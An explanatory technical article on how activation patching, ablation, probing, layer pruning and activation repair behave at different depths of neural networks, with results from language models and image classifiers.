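# At What Depth Information Can Be Removed From or Edited in a Neural Network, and Whether the Patterns Generalise

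## What does it mean to remove or edit information at a given depth?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of steps called layers. Researchers and engineers often want to change what a trained network contains without retraining it from scratch. They may want to make it smaller, correct a fact, stop it from producing instructions for culturing a pathogen, or study how it works. Nearly every method for doing this requires choosing a layer or a range of layers, and the same operation can leave the output unchanged at one depth and ruin it at another.

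### Layers and the residual stream

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input. A change to the weights therefore lasts, while a change to the activations affects only a single run.

Most of the evidence about depth comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector they received. The running total is called the residual stream. If x(l) is the vector after l layers, then

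x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)),

where f stands for everything the next layer computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, unroll this rule down to the first layer: the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the contributions so far. Image classifiers of the "residual network" type follow the same additive scheme.

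Intervening at a single layer is possible because the layers' contributions are added together. If one layer's contribution is removed, the next layer still receives a vector of the right size, with most of its content intact. But each later layer computes its own contribution from the running total, so removing one contribution also changes the later ones, sometimes in ways that make up for the loss.

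Networks have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5, but they may not perform the same function.

### Five interventions

| Intervention | What changes | For how long | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a layer (depth pruning) | The layer's contribution disappears and x(l) passes straight to the next layer | Permanently | The smaller network performs about as well as the full one |
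| Erase a property from activations (linear erasure) | The part of the activations from which a linear classifier could predict the property | Only while the erasing step runs | A newly trained linear classifier does no better than guessing, and other information survives |
| Replace activations (activation patching) | Activations at a chosen layer and position give way to those from another input | One run | The output shifts towards the other input's answer |
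| Add a vector (activation steering) | The residual stream moves in a chosen direction | Only while someone adds the vector | Behaviour changes as intended and the text stays coherent |
| Rewrite weights (knowledge editing, unlearning) | The weights of chosen layers | Permanently | The model gives the new answer, or behaves as if it lacked the knowledge, and unrelated abilities survive |

As the last column shows, deletion succeeds at a layer when the output barely changes, whereas patching succeeds when the output does change. A layer may therefore be useless for one purpose precisely because it is ideal for the other, so "the best layer" is meaningful only for a specified intervention and test.

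### Running and reading a layer sweep

Most claims about depth are based on a layer sweep. The experimenter applies the same operation to each layer in turn, restoring the network before moving to the next, and plots the effect against depth.

The easiest way to compare layers is to read their activations without changing them, using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations at one layer. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained probes at 13 points in a 12-layer vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One probe predicted whether a patch contained the boundary of an object. Its score (average precision, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.456 before the first layer to 0.833 after layer 5, then fell to 0.617 after layer 12. The same probe on a network with random weights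 stayed near 0.60 at almost every layer, so a good part of the trained network's score is not evidence of learning.

The choice of a single peak layer can also be close to arbitrary. Sanghavi places the peak for a second property, the distance of a patch from the camera, at layer 8, and treats the lag behind layer 5 as the central result. But the linear probe's error curve for distance has a plateau, with an average error of 0.0875 at both layers.

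Activation patching sweeps through a model's layers and intervenes at each one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To apply it to the fact that Paris is in France, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is in the country of" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of", but overwrites the activations at one layer and one token position with the saved ones, and records how far the model's scores move from "France" towards "Japan". The researcher repeats this second run for each layer.

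The model's architecture determines both ends of the resulting curve. Swapping the residual stream at the city's position before the first layer amounts to changing the prompt, so the answer must change. The same swap after the last layer has no effect, because the model produces its answer at the final word, "of", and no attention step remains to move information there. The experiment measures where between those ends the effect falls. At the position of "of", the curve runs in the opposite direction, from no effect to a complete one, so a claim such as "the country is at layer 15" must also specify a position.

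The direction of the swap also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run to show which are necessary for the answer, from denoising, which puts normal activations into an altered run to show which are enough to restore it. Suppose two layers each supply the country and either alone is enough. Noising them one at a time finds neither, because the other layer still supplies the country, while denoising them one at a time finds both. If the model needs both layers together, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could also lead to different interpretations of the same model.

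A patch also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping Tokyo for Paris shows where the model handles the city, but not where it recognises that the question is about a country, because both prompts contain that question. To find that, one would compare "Paris is in the country of" with "Paris is in the continent of".

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, but the network still needs some value in its place. To compare the options, we can write the component's output on input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to distinguish zero ablation, which removes both terms, from mean ablation, which keeps μ and removes δ(x). Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, μ + δ(x′), which keeps the average but replaces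 the part specific to x.

Replacing a component's output with zero can be badly misleading. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example from Neel Nanda. A component that always adds 100 to the residual stream carries no information about the input, but later layers depend on the 100, so zeroing it may ruin the output. Mean ablation has the opposite problem, because it leaves in place any information shared by all the prompts. If every prompt in the test set asks for a country, the average still includes the information that the answer is a country.

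Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, name the two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by making the network treat the input as a different one, or by producing a combination that did not occur in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By these figures, most of the damage measured with the usual methods came from spoofing.

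That result comes from one small model and one narrow task, and the gap does not always appear. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between zero and mean ablation when it removed neurons from a vision transformer. It seems safest to choose the replacement value according to the question. Deleting a layer is the same as zero-ablating f(x(l)), since x(l) then passes through unchanged. Zero is therefore the right value for testing whether a network can run without the layer, but a poor one for measuring what information the layer adds about a particular input.

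### Four claims about one fact

Suppose a sweep singles out layer 20 of a 32-layer model for the fact that Paris is in France. At least four different statements might follow:

- A probe can read "France" from the activations at layer 20.
- The model uses that information at layer 20 to produce its answer.
- Changing layer 20 changes the answer.
- The weights of layer 20 store the fact.

People slide between these constantly, and each can hold where another fails.

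Information can remain readable in a network after the network has stopped using it. After the last layer, a probe at the position of "Paris" may still recover "France", although nothing at that position can any longer affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something similar in a vision transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, probes could accurately read the count from the patches showing the objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the network's output. In the middle layers, patches influenced the output even though probes could barely read the count from them. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have intervened too late to change the output.

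Sometimes probe accuracy across layers gives no guidance on where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports near-perfect probe accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, and warns against concluding that the layers are causally equivalent.

The gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses also appears within a single set of activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, into features and ranked them by how much a truthfulness probe relied on them and by how much they drove the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe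 and 1% for random ones. The probe was a poor guide to what the model used, though better than chance.

What an intervention shows depends on what the experimenter measures afterwards. Sanghavi removed from the vision transformer's activations the single direction that the distance probe reads. At layer 5 the probe's error rose by 162%, while removing random directions left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the probe's information lies along one direction. But a change in the probe's predictions doesn't show whether the network uses distance to classify images. Testing that requires measuring how the removal affects the classifications.

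Changing layer 20 can change the answer for reasons that have nothing to do with France. Zeroing the layer might damage the model's grasp of English, which would remove "France" along with every other sensible answer. A fair test has to check that an intervention changes only the information it targets. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) built such a test from 3,552 cities and other kinds of entity. An intervention on the country should change the answer for Paris to the answer for Tokyo when the prompt asks for the country, but leave the answer alone when the prompt asks for something else, such as the language. The score is the average of the two success rates. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 50%, which is the baseline for judging a reported score of 60%.

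A layer may have contributed to an answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one by one on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle attention layer, changes in later layers restored roughly 70% of the score that the favoured answer would otherwise have lost. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the favoured answer's score lowered it less. An ablation sweep measures only the effect that remains after this self-repair, so it can understate the importance of layers for which the network has a backup.

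Storage is the hardest of the four to establish. The residual stream at layer 20 is a sum of everything earlier layers wrote. If the MLP at layer 8 supplied "France", replacing the whole vector at layer 20 will still change the answer, even if layer 20's weights never contained the fact. A readable answer also may not come from the weights at all. If a prompt states that the invented town of Velk is in the invented country of Zarnia, the model's activations may carry "Zarnia" through many layers, although the model never learned this in training. Barez and colleagues add that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces. A method such as causal tracing, which uses activation patching to look for where a model recalls a fact, may therefore point to one layer when the best place to rewrite the fact is another.

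For each of the five interventions, researchers ask at what depth it works, by its own standard of success. They also ask whether that depth stays the same when the task, the kind of input or the model changes.

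## Which layers can be deleted whole?

Depth pruning deletes whole layers from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. The hard part is choosing which layers to delete. There are about 28 million ways to pick 9 layers out of 32, too many to test, so researchers give each layer a quickly computed score for how much it changes the residual stream and delete the layers that change it least.

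### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score called Block Influence. It relies on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If x(l) enters a layer and x(l+1) leaves it, the layer's score is

BI = 1 − the average of cos(x(l), x(l+1)),

with the average taken over every token position in a sample of text. A layer that never turns the vector scores 0.

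Men and colleagues ran each full model over unlabelled passages from a collection of books, scored every layer and deleted the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. They removed about a quarter of the weights from four models, two from Meta's Llama 2 family and two from the Chinese company Baichuan. The table gives results for two of their thirteen tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many school and professional subjects, where guessing scores 25. In XSum, the model writes a short summary of an article.

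| Model | Weights removed | MMLU, before and after | XSum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4, 44.0 | 19.4, 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0, 54.7 | 23.5, 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9, 45.8 | 20.8, 0.0 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5, 52.1 | 25.0, 15.1 |

Averaged over all thirteen tests, the pruned models kept between 85% and 92% of their original performance. (The paper's introduction gives the pruned Llama 2 13B's MMLU score as 52.2 rather than 54.7.) When Men and colleagues deleted layers one at a time, performance fell least for layers in the middle and later parts of the network. It fell much more when they deleted the last layer or one of the first few.

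### Angular distance

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored blocks of consecutive layers rather than single ones. Their measure is the angle itself, as a fraction of a half turn:

d = (1/π) arccos( cos(x(l), x(l+n)) ).

It is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They measured it only at the last token of each text, because in these models that is the only position whose vector depends on the whole text. The procedure has five steps:

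1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. For every possible starting layer, measure the average angular distance between the vector entering the block of n layers and the vector leaving it.
3. Find the block with the smallest distance.
4. Delete that block and connect the layers on either side.
5. If necessary, repair ("heal") the model with light fine-tuning.

For the repair they used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, and each experiment fitted on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor.

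As more layers were removed, MMLU scores stayed roughly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in Alibaba's Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could lose close to half of its 80 layers before its score collapsed. The repaired models' loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly they predict the next token, rose slowly and steadily, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores fell.

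Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which keeps the last layer and deletes the n layers just before it. This did much worse than choosing the block by angle until the pruned models were repaired by fine-tuning, after which the two rules performed about equally well. Measuring angles therefore seems to matter most when the pruned model won't be fine-tuned. The result also suggests that fine-tuning mainly fixes the mismatch between the layers on either side of the deleted block, rather than teaching the model much that is new.

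### Why late layers barely turn the residual stream

Both measures favour deleting late layers, and some of that preference follows from simple geometry. Most current language models use pre-norm, which means that each layer rescales its input to a standard size before computing anything:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(Norm(x(l))).

A layer's contribution doesn't automatically grow with the residual stream. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the running total, the total after l layers has length √l, by Pythagoras' theorem. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same growth, on average, for random, independent contributions.

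The next layer then turns the stream by arctan(1/√l), which is 27 degrees after 4 layers, 11 degrees after 25 and 6 degrees after 80. Block Influence therefore falls from about 0.11 after 4 layers to 0.02 after 25. Likewise, a block of ten layers turns the stream by 45 degrees if ten layers precede it, but by only 27 degrees if forty do.

In this idealised network, every layer contributes the same amount of equally new material. Block Influence would still rank the layers strictly by position and select the last ones for deletion. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a layer contributes little.

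Trained networks differ from the idealised one because training can enlarge the later layers' contributions. To overwrite the stream after l layers, a layer would need to produce a vector of length about √l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training, discourages such long vectors. They measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

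The square-root argument predicts a smooth decline, so it can't account for that sudden drop. The contributions also weren't at right angles to the stream. Through much of the first half they pointed partly against it, which would erase some of its content. Around the middle they began to point along it, strengthening what was already there. Something about the computation changes halfway through, besides the effect of the stream growing longer.

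Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute most of the effect to pre-norm. They deleted single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, all pre-norm, and for most late layers the deletion made little difference to MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, the late layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT-Large uses post-norm, an older design that rescales the stream after each addition, so the stream's length cannot build up.

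BERT differs from the other models in many ways, and they tested it on a different task. For a cleaner comparison, they trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalisation was placed, and found the same reversal. This is the best evidence for their explanation, but the test was hard for such small models. A pre-norm model nearly twice their size scored only about 40% on it after fine-tuning, and guessing scores about 25%, so the small models probably had little performance to lose.

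Assuming independent, normally distributed vectors and weights, their proof shows only that the variance of the stream, roughly its squared length, grows somewhere between linearly and exponentially with depth. The abstract describes this growth as exponential. Linear growth of the variance is the square-root growth of length described above. The stronger conclusion, that very deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged, depends on exponential growth.

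Sun and colleagues also proposed a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In the 130-million-parameter model, it held the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with as much as 175 without it. Deleting deep layers from that model then did more damage. A one-billion-parameter model also predicted text better with the scaling. Late layers are therefore removable partly because of how people build and train networks.

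In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compared networks with up to 512 layers, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256. The finding that deep models underuse their layers has held up better than this remedy. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found in controlled experiments that deeper models made poorer use of their layers, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found underused depth in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained for reasoning. The 2025 paper also warns that the field still lacks well-validated measures of effective depth.

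### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

The XSum column in the table above is evidence that removable layers are not useless. Men and colleagues provide a starker example, in which they deleted 9 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. The model's MMLU score barely moved, from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is in effect guessing among at each step, rose from 8 to 41. The compressed model ran 19% faster.

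Part of the difference comes from how multiple-choice tests are scored. The evaluator compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers, so a model with badly distorted probabilities still gets the question right if it ranks the correct letter above the other three. To write an answer, the model has to pick a suitable token from its entire vocabulary at every step.

Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt through a language model normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and compared the contributions of all the layers after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the later layers' contributions only slightly and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. But it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next word, using information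 assembled by the first half. A layer in the second half can therefore look redundant by most internal measures and still matter for every word the model writes.

Men and colleagues suspected that small errors pile up over a long answer. This is plausible, because if each token has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. But two experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation.

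In the first, Gromov and colleagues prompted pruned versions of Llama 2 70B to write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Scores again stayed flat over a fairly wide range of pruning, although the unpruned model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly. Performance on GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any layers, as did performance on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that is multiple-choice like MMLU. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

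In the second experiment, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*) deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of each answer. Deleting a layer near the middle substantially reduced accuracy. Errors can't accumulate over a single token, so the deletion must have damaged the model's ability to do arithmetic. Other deletions damaged other skills. For example, Qwen2.5 7B often failed to balance the parentheses in its code after layer 23 was deleted.

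Repetitive or rambling text, another common effect of pruning, doesn't explain the losses either. Qwen and Llama still wrote largely fluent text when the layers removed were near those whose removal hurt them most on maths and code. With layer 24 removed, Mistral 7B rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its test scores didn't drop.

These results make it hard to say that reasoning generally happens in the deep layers. The arithmetic failures came from deleting middle layers in Llama and deeper ones in Qwen. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 problems at each level of difficulty and found no sign that harder maths problems or questions with more steps relied more on late layers. Deep layers can be necessary for maths even if the extra steps of a hard problem happen elsewhere.

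Fine-tuning a pruned model restores its scores on multiple-choice tasks much more easily than on tasks that require generating text. Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from several models, then trained each pruned model on answers generated by the original model. A Llama model pruned by Block Influence recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks, but only 63% on text generation.

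They then made the conditions as favourable as they could by retraining all the weights on GSM8K's training problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

More training might close the gap, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible. They also examined Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retraining on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it kept about half of the original performance on GSM8K. Minitron's developers chose the layers and training data differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that extensive retraining doesn't guarantee full recovery.

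### Where cosine similarity misleads

Block Influence is based on cosine similarity, so it ignores changes in the length of the residual stream. If a layer doubles the stream's length without changing its direction, its Block Influence is 0 and it ranks first for deletion, even though its contribution is as long as the stream itself. The next layer normalises its input, so its output would be the same with or without the doubling. With the doubling, however, that output is added to a vector twice as long and turns it only about half as far. Deleting the layer that doubles the length would therefore roughly double the influence of each of the small contributions that follow.

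Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, suspected that this blind spot was behind some sudden failures. When they pruned by Block Influence, Llama 2 7B degraded gradually, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed after a certain number of deletions. Their own score combines dissimilarity of direction with the size of the change a layer makes:

score = α × size of change + (1 − α) × dissimilarity,

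with both terms rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One version measures size by the average squared change, which gives great weight to rare, large changes. The other uses the average absolute change, which reflects what a layer routinely does. A search picks the α that gives the pruned model the lowest perplexity on 100 text samples.

On Llama 3.1 8B, SimDiff's advantage over Block Influence depended heavily on the number of layers removed. With six removed, Block Influence averaged 52.8 over eight tests and the squared version of SimDiff averaged 53.0, against 62.8 for the intact model. With eight removed, Block Influence averaged 36.8 and SimDiff 49.0. With twelve removed, the two were nearly level again at 38.7 and 38.8, although the absolute version of SimDiff reached 41.2.

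The advantage that Chen and colleagues report on Llama 2 7B is weaker still. With a quarter of the layers removed, the squared version of SimDiff averaged 44.7 over ten tests and Block Influence averaged 43.3. SimDiff leads only because of one pronoun-resolution test, on which its pruned model scored 60.6, far above the unpruned model's 37.5. Without that test, Block Influence leads by 44.0 to 43.0.

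Performance also collapsed when the absolute version relied almost entirely on size (α = 0.9). The results are good evidence that cosine similarity alone can pick a disastrous set of layers to delete. They are weaker evidence that adding size reliably prevents this, and they don't establish that ignoring length caused the collapses.

### Removing part of a layer

A single score for a whole layer can also hide differences between its parts. When Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only that layer's attention raised it to just 7.65, while removing only its MLP raised it to 12.4. They suggest that the final MLP helps turn the residual stream into a choice of token, which would explain why deleting the last layer does more damage than deleting other late layers usually does.

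LASER, which Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in *The Truth Is in There* (2023), cuts more finely still. It keeps the layer and simplifies one of its weight matrices. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of decreasing size σ. LASER keeps the largest pieces and discards the rest. Sharma and colleagues found that this sometimes improved a model's accuracy, most often when they cut MLP matrices in late layers. They searched for the best layer, matrix and amount to cut for each task, so the gains describe well-chosen cuts and not what a typical late layer would tolerate. Still, an improvement is hard to square with the idea that late layers are merely idle. Some of what a late MLP adds can evidently count against the right answer, in which case removing that part may help where removing the whole layer would not.

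### Why damage from several deletions does not add up

It would be convenient to delete each layer once, record the damage, and add up the figures for any set of layers. This fails even in a network with two layers, A and B. The intact network turns x into

x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)).

Deleting A leaves x + B(x). Deleting B leaves x + A(x), and deleting both leaves x. If we subtract each result from the intact output, the two single losses add up to more than the joint loss, or less, by exactly

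B(x + A(x)) − B(x).

This difference is zero only if B computes the same thing whether or not A has run. Gromov and colleagues note that transformer layers are not independent in this way.

The sum can be too high or too low. If B only processes something that A supplies, deleting A already removes B's contribution, so the sum counts that contribution twice. If B is a backup that contributes only when A is missing, a case of self-repair, deleting either one does no harm, but deleting both removes everything they contribute.

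A model can also change a lot before its top-ranked answer does, so test scores may not fall steadily as layers are deleted. On Llama 3.1 8B, deleting four layers by Block Influence lowered the average score over the eight tests from 62.8 to 56.5, and deleting six lowered it to 52.8. Deleting eight lowered it to 36.8, and that 16-point drop was larger than the drop from the first six deletions combined. With ten layers deleted, the average rose to 39.2.

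That last rise is probably not a real recovery. Guessing would average about 34 on these tests, so there was little ability left to measure. About three-quarters of the rise came from one yes-or-no test, where the score went from 38% to 52%, which is about chance.

Perplexity likewise rose faster as more layers were deleted. In the compressed Llama 2 7B, the first deletion raised it by 4%, from 8.0 to 8.4, and the ninth raised it by 83%, from 22 to 41. The ninth layer deleted also had a higher Block Influence than the first, so interaction between deletions is only part of the reason.

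A small change in the set of deleted layers can have a large effect. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama 2 7B, its XSum score fell to 0.7. Chen and colleagues removed eight layers, chosen by the same criterion but with layer scores computed on different text, and the model still scored 10.1.

Gromov and colleagues score a block of layers as a unit. The score reflects how the layers together rotate the residual stream, but not how later layers will respond to the altered input. Shrestha and colleagues therefore use single-layer deletions only to diagnose which skills are at risk, and test the actual combination of deletions separately.

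## Until what depth can information be removed from where it entered?

Deleting a layer removes its contribution at every position in the input. A narrower intervention keeps all the layers and changes the activations only at the positions where a piece of information entered, such as the tokens of a name or the patches showing a photograph's background. This has less effect at deeper layers, because earlier layers have already copied the information to other positions.

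There are two ways to find the depth at which removing information from where it entered stops working. One is to replace the activations at those positions with activations from a run in which the information was absent (activation patching). The other is to block the connections that carry information from those positions to the rest of the network.

### Swapping the background at each layer

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced activations in image classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading cues. Their first dataset, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can do well by classifying the background. In the second, UrbanCars, the network has to tell urban cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car in 95%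 of training images, and so does a second object placed in the scene.

Wang and Lu gave each image a partner that showed the same bird or car in the same place without the cue. To remove a background, they substituted one of the opposite kind, such as land for water. To remove the extra object in UrbanCars, they restored the scenery behind it. They then applied activation patching to the original image at each layer in turn, replacing the activations at the positions covered by the cue with the partner's and leaving all others unchanged. They recorded the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the class the network chose for the original image.

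The withdrawability score compares the effect of this replacement with the effect of removing the cue from the image itself:

W = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − cue-free logit).

Suppose the network gives "waterbird" a logit of 5.0 for the original image and 2.0 for its partner. If replacing the background's activations at some layer lowers the logit to 2.6, then W = (5.0 − 2.6) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.8. The replacement reproduces 80% of the effect of changing the background in the photograph. If the same replacement at a deeper layer lowers the logit only to 4.4, W is 0.2.

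Wang and Lu call the loss of local control "evidence lock-in". It begins at the first layer where W is at most 0.2 and remains so for three measured layers in a row. They left out images where removing the cue lowered the logit by less than 0.5, because a tiny denominator would make W erratic.

A second score, locality, measures where the two runs differ. At each position, Wang and Lu took the distance between the original activations and the partner's, and then calculated

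L = sum of the distances at the cue's positions / sum of the distances at all positions.

If the distances add up to 6 on the background and 4 elsewhere, L is 0.6. Locality can fall while W stays high if the cue has spread to other positions but changing its original positions still changes the answer. Among pairs where both scores fell far enough to count, locality fell first in 80% to 88%, depending on the dataset and network.

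The thresholds make that order more likely, however. Locality counts as having fallen once it has halved, whereas W has to drop to 0.2, so two curves declining in step would produce the same order. Locality also depends on the size of the cue. If a background fills 70% of the picture, a difference spread evenly over the whole picture still has a locality of 0.7.

### Where local control ends

Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network in which each location takes in information from its neighbours, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer in which any patch can take in information from any other in a single layer. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the first measured point to 1 at the last.

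| Dataset and network | Image–cue pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57–0.75 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54–0.71 |

In the 12-layer vision transformer, the median for Waterbirds is about layer 7, and the middle half of the pairs fall between layers 6 and 8. Averaged over the four combinations, 6.3% of pairs were locked in too early to leave any usable layer beforehand, and about 10% never met the criterion.

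Some of this spread comes from the measurement. Wang and Lu built a second partner for 2,312 images, with a background drawn at random instead of from the opposite kind. The median change in an image's lock-in depth was 0.11, which is large compared with a middle range 0.15 to 0.18 wide. But the two sets of depths had a rank correlation of 0.79, so images that lock in early with one partner tend to do so with the other.

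The depth also depends on how much of the picture the experimenter replaces. When Wang and Lu extended the replaced region beyond the edges of the cue, lock-in came later but remained common. Replacing unrelated regions, or swapping one water background for another, did not reproduce the pattern. The effect is therefore specific to the cue, but the figure of 0.6 of the way through depends on both the network and the mask.

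In the vision transformer, changing the image patches must eventually stop controlling the output. A standard ViT-B/16 classifies an image from a special class token, which Wang and Lu never replaced, so changing the patches after the last layer can have no effect, as with "Paris" in the language-model example.

ResNet-50 has no such token and computes the logits from the average of its final activations over all locations. At the last block, W is therefore exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the cue's own locations. If a background's W is still 0.2 there, the other 80% of its effect must come from locations that the bird almost fills. That is possible because each late location depends on a large part of the picture, but the result is surprising and deserves independent replication.

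### Repairing the activations before and after lock-in

Ordinary photographs don't come with a matched copy that lacks the cue. Wang and Lu's method, Evidence Reset, therefore uses the activations around the cue to estimate what the activations at its positions would have been without it. They trained a small network to make this estimate. A second small network takes the image and a mask marking the cue, and either selects the layer at which to substitute the estimated activations or leaves the image alone. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

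During training, the target is whichever layer before lock-in has the highest score, (1 − L) × W. At a layer where the cue has not spread, L is 1 and the score is 0. At a layer with L = 0.6 and W = 0.8, the score is 0.32. The score is therefore higher at layers where the cue has begun to spread but local replacement still works.

To test whether lock-in matters for repair, Wang and Lu applied the trained repair network at every layer and compared the best result before lock-in with the best result after it. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of object and cue that the classifier gets wrong most often. The best result before lock-in was higher by 7.4 points (ResNet-50) and 8.6 points (ViT-B/16) on Waterbirds, and by 6.1 and 7.0 points on UrbanCars.

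These gaps probably overstate the effect of lock-in. For each image, the repair network was trained only at a layer before lock-in, so it may also do worse at later layers because it was rarely trained on them. The decline is also gradual. On average, repaired images were classified correctly 94.1% of the time one layer before lock-in, 91.8% at lock-in, 89.2% one layer later and 87.1% three or more layers later.

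The next table shows the gain from choosing a layer for each image. The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over the two networks.

| Repair | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| At the best single layer for all images | 91.4 | 73.9 |
| At a layer predicted for each image (Evidence Reset) | 93.8 | 77.3 |
| At the target layer, calculated with the partner image | 94.8 | 79.1 |

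Choosing a layer for each image adds 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. It beat the best fixed layer in all twelve combinations of dataset, network and random seed, but repairing at one well-chosen layer gives most of the improvement over the unrepaired classifier. A badly chosen fixed layer lowers the score by more than choosing a layer for each image raises it. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a fixed repair scored 87.6 at a depth of 0.10, 90.3 at 0.50 and 81.9 at 0.92.

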